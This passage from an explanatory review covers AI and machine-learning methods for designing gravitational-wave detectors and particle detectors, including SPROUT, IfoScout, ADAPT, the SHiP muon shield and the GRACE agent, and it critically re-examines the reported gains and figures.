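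Miao and colleagues had found the same limit when they compared human designs. The layouts differed clearly in quantum noise at low frequencies, but thermal noise hid most of the differences. They concluded that the choice between layouts should depend mainly on their complexity, unless someone could greatly reduce the thermal noise.

**Ground vibration** matters most at low frequencies. The main comparisons leave it out, although the zoo includes some designs that still beat Voyager when the simulation adds seismic and thermal noise. The Caltech page lists further effects that were missing from the search:

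- thermal motion in the fibres that suspend the mirrors
- changes in local gravity as the ground and air near the mirrors move
- noise from the systems that keep the mirrors aligned
- instabilities in which strong light makes a mirror vibrate

The same page contradicts the preprint about which noise sources count in the search's score. According to the page, the score includes thermal noise from mirror coatings but not laser noise, while the preprint describes the reverse for its main results.

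Existing detectors show how much these effects can matter. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *Report from the LSC Post-O5 Study Group* (2024) compares LIGO's best performance with the theoretical noise of A+, its current upgrade programme. Real noise was about 4 times the A+ design level at 20 hertz and about 30 times at 10 hertz. In the 10 to 30 hertz band, the best new layout beats the re-tuned Voyager by a factor of at most 2.2. Detecting black holes from the earliest stars would first require closing the much larger gap between existing designs and real machines.

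### Precision and control

Manufacturers cannot make a mirror with exactly the transmission that the program chose, so Krenn and colleagues tested their three simplified designs by changing one setting at a time, first by 1 per cent and then by 0.1 per cent. Re-adjusting the settings that operators could change in a finished detector, such as laser power and phase, restored the sensitivity in most cases, but a few components would have to be very precise. The Caltech page reports that some beam splitters need an accuracy of about 0.1 per cent, while other parts tolerate errors of 10 per cent.

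Krenn and colleagues also changed all the settings at once by random amounts of up to about 0.1 per cent. The designs clearly lost sensitivity, but the researchers did not consider the loss unreasonable. The search ignored tolerances, and the researchers suggest including them in the score in future, which would favour designs that still work when parts are slightly inaccurate.

Controlling the detector is a separate problem. *Interferometer Techniques for Gravitational-Wave Detection* (Bond, Brown and colleagues, 2015) explains that a complex detector has about seven highly sensitive components and around 20 distances and angles that operators must measure and correct continuously. Some angles have to be right to within a few billionths of a radian. Light builds up in the cavities only when all the parts are very close to the right position, and getting them there at the same time is often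 harder than keeping them there.

The search scored each design as if it were already running in this ideal state, without checking whether operators could bring a detector into that state or hold it there. The new layouts have one fewer distance to control in the arms, but their extra cavities add others. Krenn and colleagues list control, thermal noise and light loss among the questions that still need detailed study.

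The limits on squeezing were optimistic as well. The search allowed up to 10 decibels, which reduces the strain noise to about a third. A presentation by LIGO (2023) gave the current level as up to 6 decibels, which reduces it to about half. Voyager's plan also assumes 10 decibels, so the new designs gain no unfair advantage over it, but all the simulated detectors perform better than current technology would allow.

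### Voyager is still only a plan

Voyager would use 200-kilogram silicon mirrors at −150 °C and laser light with a wavelength of about 2 micrometres, inside LIGO's existing vacuum tubes. Space.com called it LIGO's "upcoming" upgrade, and Caltech Experimental Gravity's *LIGO Voyager*, another web page from Adhikari's group, calls it the planned next major upgrade.

By May 2023, before the preprint on the new layouts appeared, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's study group, which included Adhikari, had recommended a different upgrade called A♯ ("A sharp"). It would keep glass mirrors at room temperature but increase their mass to 100 kilograms, and add more laser power, stronger squeezing and better coatings. The group expected A♯ to roughly double the sensitivity of A+ at low and high frequencies, with installation starting in 2029 at the earliest. The group considered several of Voyager's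 technologies too immature for that date and recommended further research on them.

A design that beats Voyager therefore improves on a detector that may never be built as planned. Some of the new techniques might still be useful in other detectors, but the published gains do not show how much those techniques would add to A♯. Work on the new layouts also remains computational. In a May talk at CERN, *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch (2026) presented a faster simulator and argued that researchers need new tools to understand the designs.

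### The "10 to 15 per cent" figure

Adhikari told Quanta in 2025 that if the program's insights had been available during LIGO's construction, there would have been "something like 10 or 15% better LIGO sensitivity all along". This estimate is the most widely repeated number about the work, but it does not come from the preprint.

A photo caption in the same article omits the condition and describes a new layout that "would make" the LIGO detectors 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive, which sounds like a forecast for an available upgrade. The economics blog Marginal Revolution repeated Adhikari's remark with the condition intact in *AI and the Detection of Gravity Waves* (August 2025). Nobody has rebuilt LIGO to one of these designs, so any report that AI has already made it 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive through a new layout is wrong.

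Neither Quanta nor the preprint explains how Adhikari arrived at the figure. It is far smaller than the gains over Voyager, probably in part because the real LIGO has many kinds of noise that a new layout would not reduce. A gain of that size would still be valuable, because a detector 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive at all relevant frequencies covers about 33 to 52 per cent more volume. In 2025 LIGO was detecting a black hole merger about every three days, and with that much extra volume it would detect one roughly every two days.

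The work on new layouts can be confused with another project that also involves Adhikari. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced work with LIGO on an AI method for the control system that steadies the mirrors. That method changes how the software controls the existing detector, but not the detector's layout.

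## Faster simulators, detector networks and AI agents in gravitational-wave design

The search for new detector layouts was slow mainly because it had to run the simulator Finesse for every candidate. Finesse turns an interferometer's description into a set of linear equations and solves them numerically, as *Frequency domain interferometer simulation with higher-order spatial modes* explains. The solution gives the light at every point in the instrument. One run takes about a second, but a gradient search needs many runs for each step because Finesse does not calculate the gradient.

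Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues report that one step takes 6 seconds for a grid with 29 settings (30 runs of 0.2 seconds each) and almost three and a half minutes for a grid with 169 settings (170 runs of 1.2 seconds each).

Krenn and colleagues suggested two remedies after their search: a differentiable simulator, or a neural network that imitates Finesse. Researchers have since built both.

### A differentiable version of Finesse

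*Differometor*, from Krenn's Artificial Scientist Lab, closely follows Finesse but also calculates slopes. The lab reports that optimisations can run up to 160 times faster than with Finesse. Part of this gain comes from hardware, because the lab ran Differometor on a graphics card and Finesse on a conventional processor. Differometor speeds up any search that uses it, whether over settings or over an oversized setup, but it doesn't choose designs itself.

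Some researchers doubt that gradients suit this problem. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, a 2026 review, argues that a small change to a real detector can abruptly upset its control system or let in noise from another part of the instrument. The gradient is then unavailable or meaningless. The review recommends combining surrogates with gradient-free methods such as Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary algorithms.

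The searches described so far largely avoid this difficulty because they score each detector as if it were already running in its ideal state. The objection will matter more once simulators include the control system.

### Training a network to imitate Finesse

Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues call their surrogate method SPROUT. It works as follows:

1. The researchers simulate a million interferometers with random settings in Finesse. Fewer than 5 per cent respect the power limits, usually because too much light hits the fragile detector.
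2. They train a neural network on these examples. From the settings, it predicts the sensitivity at 101 frequencies and the light power at each component.
3. They run 200,000 searches that follow the network's slopes, adding random noise that gradually fades. They save five designs from each search, which gives a million new designs.
4. They simulate the new designs in Finesse and add the correct results to the training data.
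5. They retrain the network and repeat the process, for five rounds in total.

The fourth step corrects the network's mistakes on the designs the search favours. It is also quick, because many processors can check separate designs at the same time, whereas each step in an ordinary gradient search can't start until the previous one finishes.

Interferometers are hard to imitate because changing one setting can alter the sensitivity by up to ten orders of magnitude, so the network predicts the logarithm of the sensitivity instead of the raw value. The first network, trained only on random designs, still led to valid designs far better than any in its training data.

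The researchers compared SPROUT with direct optimisation in Finesse, which they ran for five days on 256 designs of each size. The table gives the average strain noise between 1 hertz and 10 kilohertz, so lower values are better.

| Settings | Time to reach 10⁻²⁰, Finesse alone | Time to reach 10⁻²⁰, SPROUT | Best result, Finesse alone | Best result, SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 h 10 min | 54 min | 2.3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ |
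| 85 | 6 h 5 min | 1 h 50 min | Unclear | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 169 | 32 h 15 min | 3 h 24 min | 1.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.9 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The middle result for Finesse is unclear because the paper gives a best value of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ but also reports that the search reached a much better value, 10⁻²², after 90 hours.

SPROUT is faster than direct optimisation, and its advantage grows with the size of the design, from a factor of 1.3 to 9.5. On the smallest grid, however, direct optimisation eventually found a design almost five times as sensitive as SPROUT's. On the largest grid, SPROUT's best design had about 210 times less noise, but direct optimisation had completed only about 2,200 steps per design, compared with 16,384 in each SPROUT search, and might have caught up with more time. Both methods had 256 processor cores, but SPROUT also used 11 graphics processors.

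None of these designs is a candidate for a real detector. The simulations gave every mirror infinite mass, so light could not move the mirrors and there was no radiation-pressure noise. They also left out squeezed light and one-way devices. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues simplified the task to compare the two methods, and they say competing with the best detectors would require more components and layouts. SPROUT searches over settings within a grid that people have fixed, and its main proven gain is speed.

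### A network that can read different layouts

Each SPROUT network works for only one grid. In *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations*, Kannan, Papalexakis and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single network that could handle several layouts. They represented each mirror as four points, with one for the light arriving at each side and one for the light leaving it, and drew lines between points where light travels from one to the other. The network repeatedly updates its description of each point using information from connected points, so it can process any number of mirrors.

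The team produced Finesse simulations of three layouts:

- a single cavity made of two facing mirrors
- two simple cavities joined together
- a LIGO-style arm cavity joined to the cavity at the detector's output

None of these is a complete detector with two arms. The team trained one network on the first and third layouts and tested it on all three. The average error in the logarithm of the light power was 0.54 for the first and 0.25 for the third, but 3.01 for the second, which was left out of training. An error of 3.01 means the predicted power is typically wrong by a factor of about 20 if the logarithm is natural, or about 1,000 if it is base ten. In another test in the same paper, the team reports an error of only 0.71 for the omitted layout but does not explain the difference.

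The paper's headline claim is that the network runs 815 times faster than existing software, which roughly matches the comparison with SIS, a simulator slower than Finesse. Finesse took 2.86 seconds for a run that took the network 0.018 seconds, a speedup of about 160 times. In a complete optimisation of the two-mirror cavity, the network was only about three times faster (54 seconds instead of 171), because converting each design into the network's format took time. Both methods found the best solution.

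The network predicts light powers and beam shapes but not strain sensitivity, so it cannot score a gravitational-wave detector by itself. Kannan and colleagues suggest using it to reject poor designs before running a slower simulator on the rest. This could speed up a search, but the team did not use the network to look for new layouts or better detectors.

### IfoScout: where to put the detectors

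A detector's sensitivity also depends on the length of its arms, which depends on the land available. Planners usually settle on a detector first and then look for a site. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) present IfoScout, a program that evaluates the detector and the landscape together. They tested it on a fictional network of two L-shaped detectors in the Spanish countryside, one in the Páramo Leonés in the north-west and one near Alcázar de San Juan, south of Madrid.

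In the first stage, a reinforcement-learning agent places the detectors. It receives maps and elevation data for both sites, and can move the corner of each L-shaped detector and the end of one arm north, south, east or west, in small or large steps. These two points determine the detector's position, length and orientation.

The reward increases with arm length, a proxy for sensitivity. It falls if an arm crosses a road, needs a tunnel or a bridge, or ends too close to the edge of the site. An arm can run up to 5 metres above or below the ground before the program counts it as needing supports or a tunnel. The penalty is much larger if an arm crosses a village, wind farm, quarry, nature reserve or river. The agent may pass through such positions on the way to a better one, but the program does not save them as results.

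The reward also favours an angle of 45 degrees between the two detectors. At this angle, the network can locate individual mergers on the sky almost as well as possible and keeps some sensitivity to the faint background of waves from many distant sources.

The second stage starts from the design of Advanced LIGO. A differentiable simulator extends the arms to the chosen length and adjusts the curvature of the mirrors at their ends to maximise the distance at which the detector could confidently register two merging neutron stars. All other settings stay as they are in LIGO.

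The mirrors have to keep the light trapped between them, which they do only if the product of their g values is between 0 and 1. A mirror's g value is 1 − L/R, where L is the length of the arm and R is the mirror's radius of curvature. In a 12-kilometre arm with identical mirrors, a radius of 6.5 kilometres gives a stable product of 0.72, but reducing the radius to 5.9 kilometres raises the product to 1.07, which is unstable.

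In the simulation, moving closer to this limit widens the beam and reduces thermal noise, so an unrestricted search would go too far. The researchers therefore chose a safety margin, and the program removes the part of each step that would take the design past it.

The researchers ran the trained agent from 12 random starting positions, looked through the best results of each run, and picked three networks that represent different compromises between sensitivity and construction work. The table compares each detector's range with the 195 megaparsecs (about 640 million light years) that the researchers give for Advanced LIGO, which has four-kilometre arms.

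| Network and site | Length of each arm | Tunnels | Bridges and supports | Range compared with Advanced LIGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Páramo Leonés | 12 km | 10.6 km | None | 3.6 times |
| 1, Alcázar de San Juan | 7.5 km | None | None | 2.3 times |
| 2, Páramo Leonés | 15 km | 13.5 km | 0.18 km | 4.3 times |
| 2, Alcázar de San Juan | 8 km | None | 0.04 km | 2.4 times |
| 3, Páramo Leonés | 22 km | 26.3 km | 2.5 km | 5.9 times |
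| 3, Alcázar de San Juan | 9.5 km | 8.5 km | 0.55 km | 2.9 times |

Most of the gain in range comes from the longer arms, which at 22 kilometres are 5.5 times as long as LIGO's. The range is 5.9 times LIGO's. Physicists already knew that longer arms help, so the program's contribution was to find places where they might fit. Lanchares and colleagues did not ask human planners to place detectors on the same sites, so nobody knows whether the program did better than an expert would have.

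The program's designs compromise on the angle between the detectors, which is only 21 and 27 degrees in the first two networks but 52 degrees in the third.

The researchers also corrected the results, moving some detectors by up to 500 metres, for example to put them further from a village. In the third network, one arm passed about 8 metres below what the map showed as a river. The researchers inspected the site and found a shallow canal that is empty or nearly empty all year, so they relaxed the rule and kept the design.

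The first stage treats the Earth as flat, a serious simplification for arms this long. The midpoint of a straight 22-kilometre line between two points at the same height lies about 9.5 metres below the curved surface, almost twice the 5-metre margin, so the amount of tunnelling in the table could change considerably. The two sites are also only about 400 kilometres apart, while Lanchares and colleagues cite about 2,500 kilometres as a better distance.

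IfoScout searches over detector placements and a few settings, within an optical layout chosen by people. Training the agent took less than an hour and adjusting the mirrors took about a minute per detector, so the method is useful for comparing many options. Lanchares and colleagues suggest using it for planned observatories such as Europe's Einstein Telescope, but that would require more detailed maps and simulations.

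### ADAPT: agents that improve the search program

Language models can also improve the search method itself. *ADAPT for Science* (Feng, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that write and revise two programs. One chooses the settings from which a search starts, and the other determines how to change them. The agents, which use the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, run each version of a program on practice problems and use the results to write the next one. The researchers then freeze both programs and run the final test without any language model.

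The first program draws on a library of 15,409 earlier detector designs. When it receives a new layout, it finds the 64 designs with the most similar layouts and adapts their settings. It then narrows them down in stages:

- It simulates all 64 once and keeps eight: the four best, and four that differ as much as possible from those already chosen.
- It optimises each of the eight for three minutes and keeps the best two.
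- It optimises these two for another 18 minutes each and passes the better one to the second program.

It also spends up to an hour on a separate search from a new starting point, in case the older designs are misleading.

The second program is a modified version of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent that averages recent slopes. The agents shortened its memory, so it reacts faster when the slope changes. They also made its steps shrink as time runs out, to 29 per cent of their original size at the halfway point and 5 per cent at the end.

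**The score** begins with the strain noise H at each frequency f:

H(f) = √(N² + (4 × 10⁻⁹ × A)² + (10⁻⁸ × f × F)²) / G

N is the quantum noise at the output. A and F measure how strongly the output responds to fluctuations in the laser's brightness and frequency, and G measures how strongly it responds to a gravitational wave. The simulator calculates H at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 hertz and compares each value with a fixed reference curve, H_ref. The score, or loss, is the average of log₁₀(H/H_ref), plus penalties for components that receive too much light. A component that receives twice its permitted power adds 0.5 to the loss.

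Lower losses are better. A loss of 0 means a design is on average as sensitive as the reference, and a loss of 0.30 means it has twice as much noise. The final results include only designs that stay within all the power limits, so their losses include no penalties.

The researchers tested ADAPT on eight new layouts, allowing four hours on one graphics processor per layout. They compared it with six standard optimisers and four general-purpose systems that use language models to improve programs.

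| Method | Average loss | Average noise compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.204 | 1.6 times |
| NAAdam, the best standard optimiser | 0.452 | 2.8 times |
| GEPA, the best general agent system | 0.540 | 3.5 times |
| Adam | 0.776 | 6.0 times |

ADAPT had the lowest loss of these methods on all eight layouts, although it beat GEPA by only 0.002 on one. Feng and colleagues report that it reduced the loss by 54.9 per cent compared with NAAdam, but that percentage is hard to interpret because the loss is a logarithm. If the reference curve had been twice as noisy, the same designs would have given a reduction of 164 per cent. The ratio of the noise levels does not depend on the reference, and by that measure ADAPT's designs were about 1.8 times as sensitive as NAAdam's.

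None of ADAPT's eight designs matched the detector behind the reference curve. The best had about 1.2 times as much noise and the worst about 2.6 times. The result therefore shows only that the search method is better.

Most of the improvement came from choosing a good starting point. When the researchers gave ordinary Adam the starting designs that ADAPT had chosen, its average loss fell from 0.776 to 0.256. The agents' changes to Adam reduced it to 0.204. The method therefore depends on a large library of similar designs and may work less well for an unusual layout.

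The time limit also excludes the computing time needed to develop the programs. Testing all 16 combinations of agent system, language model and reference optimiser once could take up to 256 hours on a graphics processor, before any revisions. The eight final test layouts may also not have been entirely new. Feng and colleagues say they kept these layouts out of development, but their instructions to the agents that wrote the optimiser also describe the layouts used for feedback as "held-out".

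ADAPT searches over settings and improves the design that can be found in a fixed time. In one test, the contributions of three light sources fell almost to zero, so a builder could leave them out. ADAPT can simplify a layout this way, but it cannot add or rearrange components. Running it on every layout is impractical because the inside of the grid alone allows about 134 million arrangements.

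## Particle detectors

Finesse gives the same result every time it simulates the same interferometer, but simulations of particle detectors vary from run to run because particles interact with matter at random. To compare two detector designs, a program therefore has to send many simulated particles through each.

Particle detectors record what comes out of a collision, a decay or a beam hitting a target. Large detectors combine several instruments, including tracking stations, which are thin sensors that register where a charged particle crosses them. A spectrometer has tracking stations on both sides of a magnet, so physicists can measure how much the particle's path bends and calculate its momentum, since particles with more momentum bend less.

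A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by stopping it in dense material. The particle sets off a shower of secondary particles, and sensors at different depths record part of the shower's energy. Electrons and photons produce short showers, while hadrons, such as protons and pions, produce longer, more irregular ones that are harder to measure.

Shielding keeps unwanted particles away from the sensors. Muons are the most troublesome, because they can pass through many metres of iron.

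The usual measure of quality is resolution, the spread of the measured values as a percentage of their average. A lower percentage is better. If a calorimeter has a resolution of 10 per cent, its readings for identical particles of 50 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, the usual unit of energy in particle physics) typically differ from the average by about 5 GeV.

### Why detectors are hard to optimise

Improving one part of a detector often harms another. An extra tracking station adds a measured point to each track, but its material also deflects particles slightly. The typical deflection grows roughly with the square root of the station's thickness and is inversely proportional to the particle's momentum. An extra station can therefore improve measurements of fast particles but worsen those of slow ones.

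The instruments also compete for space, cooling, power and money. In *Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence*, Figalli, Qasim and colleagues (2026) note that teams usually divide a detector into separate areas and rarely optimise it as a whole. Design takes years, and people choose the candidate designs by hand.

A large detector serves many measurements, so its designers have to decide how much each one matters. They can put these decisions into a single objective function, or use the program to find a Pareto front and choose a design from it themselves. A Pareto front is the set of designs that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another.

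The simulations are slow because the standard program, Geant4, follows every particle, and all the secondary particles it creates, step by step through the material. According to Figalli and colleagues, evaluating one design can require billions of particle paths.

Nobody can calculate the likelihood, which is the probability that a given particle would produce exactly the signals the detector recorded. A single pion can cause the same signals through an enormous number of different chains of collisions. The calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all these chains, but Geant4 can simulate only one at a time.

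Physicists usually get around this by simulating many particles and sorting the results into histograms. Vischia (2025) points out in *AI-assisted design of experiments at the frontiers of computation* that this works for analysing data but doesn't give an optimiser a slope to follow. It also becomes impractical when many quantities are considered together, since ten quantities with ten bins each need 10 billion bins.

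Slopes are also hard to get from the simulator itself, because many events in a shower either happen or don't, such as an electron emitting a photon at a given point. Only the average over many particles changes smoothly with the design. If a photon adds 10 units to a signal and appears with probability p, its average contribution is 10p, and the slope of that average is ten times the rate at which p changes with the design. Programmers can build rules like this into a differentiable simulator, but usually have to simplify the physics to do so.

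### SHiP's muon shield

SHiP is an experiment that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, approved in 2024. A beam of protons will strike a thick target, and detectors further along will look for unknown particles that hardly interact with matter. In *SHiP experiment challenges*, Ferro-Luzzi (2026) estimates that each one-second burst of protons will produce about 18 billion muons that leave the first absorber with at least 10 GeV of energy. A shield has to reduce this number by a factor of about a million.

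The team first proposed a passive shield in 2013, then turned to magnets. An iron magnet bends positive muons to one side and negative muons to the other. But the field has to loop back through the outer part of the iron, where it points the opposite way. Slower muons that reach this part bend back towards the detector, so magnets further along have to push them out again. A design change that helps deflect fast muons can let more slow ones reach the detector.

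*The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2021) describes a design for the shield with six magnets, whose shapes are defined by 42 numbers. A program used Bayesian optimisation to reduce both the number of muons that got through and the mass of the iron. The optimised shield weighed about 1,400 tonnes. Figalli and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation outperformed manual tuning on this shield.

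Researchers later used the shield to test a method based on slopes, local generative surrogate optimisation. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of designs close to the current one.
2. Simulate muons passing through each of them in Geant4.
3. Train a neural network to imitate where the muons end up, depending on the design.
4. Use the network's slope to move to a better design, then start again from there.

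Unlike SPROUT's network for interferometers, this one needs to be accurate only near the current design, which makes it easier to train. According to the review *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, this approach substantially reduces the time per iteration.

Another surrogate method, described in *Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* (2024), found a shield almost as good as the Bayesian one within 300 iterations. It also produced lighter, more compact designs that let more muons through but might fit the rest of the experiment better.

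All these methods tuned a fixed layout. People had already decided on a row of magnets and on the numbers that described each one.

### A muon scanner for molten steel

TomOpt designs scanners that use muons to look inside large objects. Denser material deflects muons more strongly, so the deflections measured by detector panels around an object can be used to make a three-dimensional map of its interior. TomOpt's simulation is differentiable from the start, so it needs no surrogate.

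The test object was a ladle, a container for molten steel. Floating impurities hide the steel's surface, so workers cannot see how full the ladle is. TomOpt adjusted the positions and sizes of the panels to estimate the level more accurately. For each set of panels, it simulated the muons, reconstructed the map, estimated the steel level and calculated the error. It then worked backwards through these steps to find how moving or resizing each panel would change the error.

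Vischia reports that optimisation significantly reduced the average squared error compared with the starting layout. This shows that the method works, but not that it beats an expert.

In a related project on a detector for neutron imaging, researchers optimised two settings. The program reached the same answer from every starting point. For one of the settings, an independent scan of many configurations had found the same value. A check like this is possible only for small problems.

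Vischia thinks these programs should give physicists a range of good designs instead of a single best one, because people can weigh practical considerations that the simulation leaves out. He also thinks that scaling the approach up to a detector at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's largest accelerator, is unfeasible with current types of processor. Even TomOpt needed specially written graphics-processor code.

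### Placing detector parts with reinforcement learning

The agent that Qasim and colleagues trained has more freedom, because it chooses how many parts to use. Anzalone calls their work the first systematic use of reinforcement learning for designing physics instruments. The work covers two simplified design problems.

In the first, the agent placed sensors in a calorimeter. It had a budget of 6 units and could choose between three types of sensor, which cost 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 units each. It could afford 50 of the cheapest sensors, 30 of the best or a mixture. At each step it received only two numbers: its current depth and the budget spent so far.

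The score was

S = −0.1 × [max(0, E50 − 8) + max(0, E100 − 5) + max(0, H50 − 25) + max(0, H100 − 18)]

E50 and E100 are the resolutions, in per cent, for electromagnetic particles (electrons and photons) at 50 and 100 GeV. H50 and H100 are the resolutions for hadrons at the same energies. Each term falls to zero once the design reaches that term's target, so a perfect score is 0.

In the second problem, the agent placed tracking stations before and after a magnet. It had up to 6 million pixels to distribute and could give each station between 500 × 500 and 1,000 × 1,000. That was enough for 24 stations at the lowest resolution or 6 at the highest, and the agent needed at least three on each side of the magnet.

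| Resolution (lower is better) | Simple human layout | Agent's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Calorimeter, electromagnetic, 50 GeV | 8.24% | 8.15% |
| Calorimeter, electromagnetic, 100 GeV | 5.94% | 5.83% |
| Calorimeter, hadrons, 50 GeV | 34.13% | 25.27% |
| Calorimeter, hadrons, 100 GeV | 24.48% | 17.79% |
| Spectrometer, 10 GeV | 5.97% | 3.74% |
| Spectrometer, 100 GeV | 13.15% | 7.87% |

For the human-designed calorimeter, the four terms in the brackets are 0.24, 0.94, 9.13 and 6.48, which gives a score of −1.68. The agent's calorimeter scores −0.13. Nearly all the improvement comes from hadrons, and the differences for electromagnetic particles are within statistical error.

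The agent learned to place sensors closer together at the front, where the short electromagnetic showers develop. Detector designers already know this principle, but nobody had given it to the agent. In the spectrometer, it didn't always spread the stations as far apart as possible. Wider spacing improves the measurement of a track's angle, but scattering in a station placed too early makes the result worse.

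The human baseline designs were weak. The calorimeter had equal numbers of sensors in its front and rear sections, and the spectrometer in the table had four evenly spaced stations on each side of the magnet. Neither was a real detector or a layout an expert had carefully optimised, so the results do not show that the agent can outperform experienced designers.

The calorimeter was also unusually easy to simulate. The sensors and the material between them had the same properties, so the researchers could run Geant4 once, record where the energy went, and reuse the data for every layout. Testing a design took about 0.02 seconds, so 100,000 designs took just over half an hour. In most real calorimeters, the sensors and the absorbing layers are made of different materials, so moving them changes the showers and requires a new simulation.

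### The same problems for language models

Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, gave both problems to four general language models from 2025 that had no special training for the task. Each model received the rules and the best designs so far, then proposed a complete new one. Ordinary software corrected any rule violations, and the same simulator as before calculated the score.

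Every model clearly improved on the simple layouts for hadrons and for the spectrometer within 350 proposals. For the calorimeter, the formula above gives −1.54 for the simple layout in this comparison, −0.45 for the best design from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and −0.07 for the reinforcement-learning design.

The team then added an optimiser that adjusted only the sensor positions. With this optimiser, Gemini's calorimeter reached −0.09. The remaining difference from reinforcement learning was smaller than the statistical uncertainty. On the spectrometer, reinforcement learning kept a small lead at 10 GeV.

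Refinement did not always help. The hadron resolutions of the calorimeter designed by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, worsened from 20–28 per cent to about 50 per cent. This is strange, because the procedure was supposed to keep the best design it found. Zoccheddu and colleagues attribute the result to a poor choice of sensor types, which the optimiser could not change.

They suggest using language models to set up the problem and propose starting designs, and reinforcement learning to improve those designs. Their comparison covers only older language models.

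### Replacing slow simulations

A fast substitute for Geant4 would help every search method. Generative models, the family of neural networks that also produces artificial images, can learn from Geant4 showers and then generate new ones at a fraction of the cost. Figalli and colleagues describe three types:

- **Generative adversarial networks** consist of two competing networks. One produces showers, and the other tries to distinguish them from Geant4's. Early versions were already orders of magnitude faster than Geant4, but their training can be unstable.
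- **Normalising flows** start with simple random numbers and transform them into a shower through a series of reversible steps.
- **Diffusion models** learn to turn random noise into a realistic shower by gradually removing the noise. They are more stable to train, and researchers have already used one to optimise a calorimeter from start to finish.

Because its steps are reversible, a normalising flow can also calculate the probability of any shower it produces, which Geant4 cannot do. Suppose a flow draws z from a standard bell curve and outputs x = 10 + 2z. To find the probability density at x = 12, it works backwards to z = 1, where the bell curve has a height of 0.242. It then divides by 2, because the transformation stretched the curve to twice its width, and gets 0.121. A real flow does the same with many variables and far more complicated transformations. The resulting likelihood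 is exact for the flow but only approximate for the real detector.

*SHiP's Muon Shield Optimization with Machine Learning* (Cattelan, Frisella and colleagues, 2026) applies faster simulation to a real design problem, the SHiP shield, by replacing all three slow parts of the calculation. A normalising flow generates the muons that enter the shield, and a second neural network predicts the magnetic field. The step that moves the muons through the iron was also replaced, but not with a neural network.

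Cattelan, Qasim and colleagues (2025) explain this last part in *Ultra-Fast Muon Transport via Histogram Sampling on GPUs*. They used Geant4 in advance to record how much momentum muons lose in matter and how far they scatter. A graphics processor then simulates tens of thousands of muons at once, drawing each loss and deflection at random from these records. This method was several orders of magnitude faster than Geant4, even when Geant4 ran on more than a thousand processor cores.

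Together, the three replacements cut the simulation time from months to hours, with no loss of accuracy according to the team. The team calls the result the first complete optimisation of the shield with the full number of muons and all realistic constraints.

The number of simulated muons matters because so few reach the tracker. Ferro-Luzzi reports about 50,000 muons per burst in the first tracking station for recent designs, or roughly one for every 360,000 that leave the absorber. If a program simulates 3.6 million muons, only about ten reach the tracker. That count typically varies by about three, so the program cannot reliably detect a 20 per cent improvement. With 500 million muons, about 1,400 reach the tracker, and the count typically varies by less than 3 per cent. The SHiP team optimised its designs with a few million muons and then checked them with 500 million.

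### GRACE, an agent that proposes changes

GRACE (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) is a language-model agent that extracts a detector's design from a written request or a published paper, builds a simplified simulation, proposes changes to the geometry or materials, and tests them. In the published tests, it used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

The agent can choose between four levels of simulation. The quickest estimates the detector's response with simple formulas. The next adds a more detailed reconstruction of the particles and takes about 5 times as much computation. Full Geant4 simulation takes 50 times as much, and following individual photons takes 500 times as much. The agent is supposed to begin with the quickest level and move up when the task requires it or a check fails. The published tests mainly used the two slowest levels, so they provide little evidence of how well the agent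 chooses between levels.

A separate module checks the results against textbook physics, such as the rule that a detector cannot register more photons than the simulation produced. The module contains no published results from the experiments, so the agent has to work out a detector's performance by simulation.

Hill and Ryoo tested GRACE on two written requests and two papers about real experiments.

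For an electron calorimeter, the agent compared three crystals and chose lead tungstate. It then compared a single block with a set of "projective" towers, which point towards the source of the particles, and chose the towers. CMS, one of the large detectors at the LHC, uses the same combination, but the request had mentioned CMS's choice as an example.

| Electron energy | Resolution, single block | Resolution, towers |
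|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GeV | 3.30% | 1.68% |
| 2 GeV | 1.49% | 1.16% |
| 5 GeV | 0.95% | 1.31% |

Hill and Ryoo report that the towers improved the average resolution by 38.7 per cent, from 2.26 to 1.38 per cent. However, the mean of the three values for the block is 1.91 per cent, which reduces the improvement to about 28 per cent. At 5 GeV, the towers had worse resolution than the block.

The muon detector had to let muons through and stop pions in layers of iron. Thickening each of the four layers from 20 to 30 centimetres made it 7.4 times as good at rejecting pions, which is plausible. But in one design, the energy that muons left in the detector rose exactly tenfold, from 62.29 MeV (thousandths of a GeV) for 5 GeV muons to 622.90 MeV for 50 GeV muons. This is implausible, because muons travel nearly the same path through the same iron at both energies, and their rate of energy loss changes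 far less than tenfold. Hill and Ryoo consider the result normal and link it to the length of the muons' path, but the simulation or the analysis probably contains an error.

**DarkSide-50**, a dark matter experiment in Italy, used a tank of liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle hits it. The real detector had 38 light sensors and collected about 8 units of signal per thousand electronvolts. GRACE's version started with 75 sensors but collected only about 1.5 units.

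The agent proposed increasing the number of sensors to 100. At the highest energy, the signal tripled, although the sensors covered only a third more area. The simulated detector also located high-energy events less precisely than low-energy ones, even though their extra light should have made them easier to locate. Hill and Ryoo acknowledge that both results should be treated with caution and that the agent did not investigate them.

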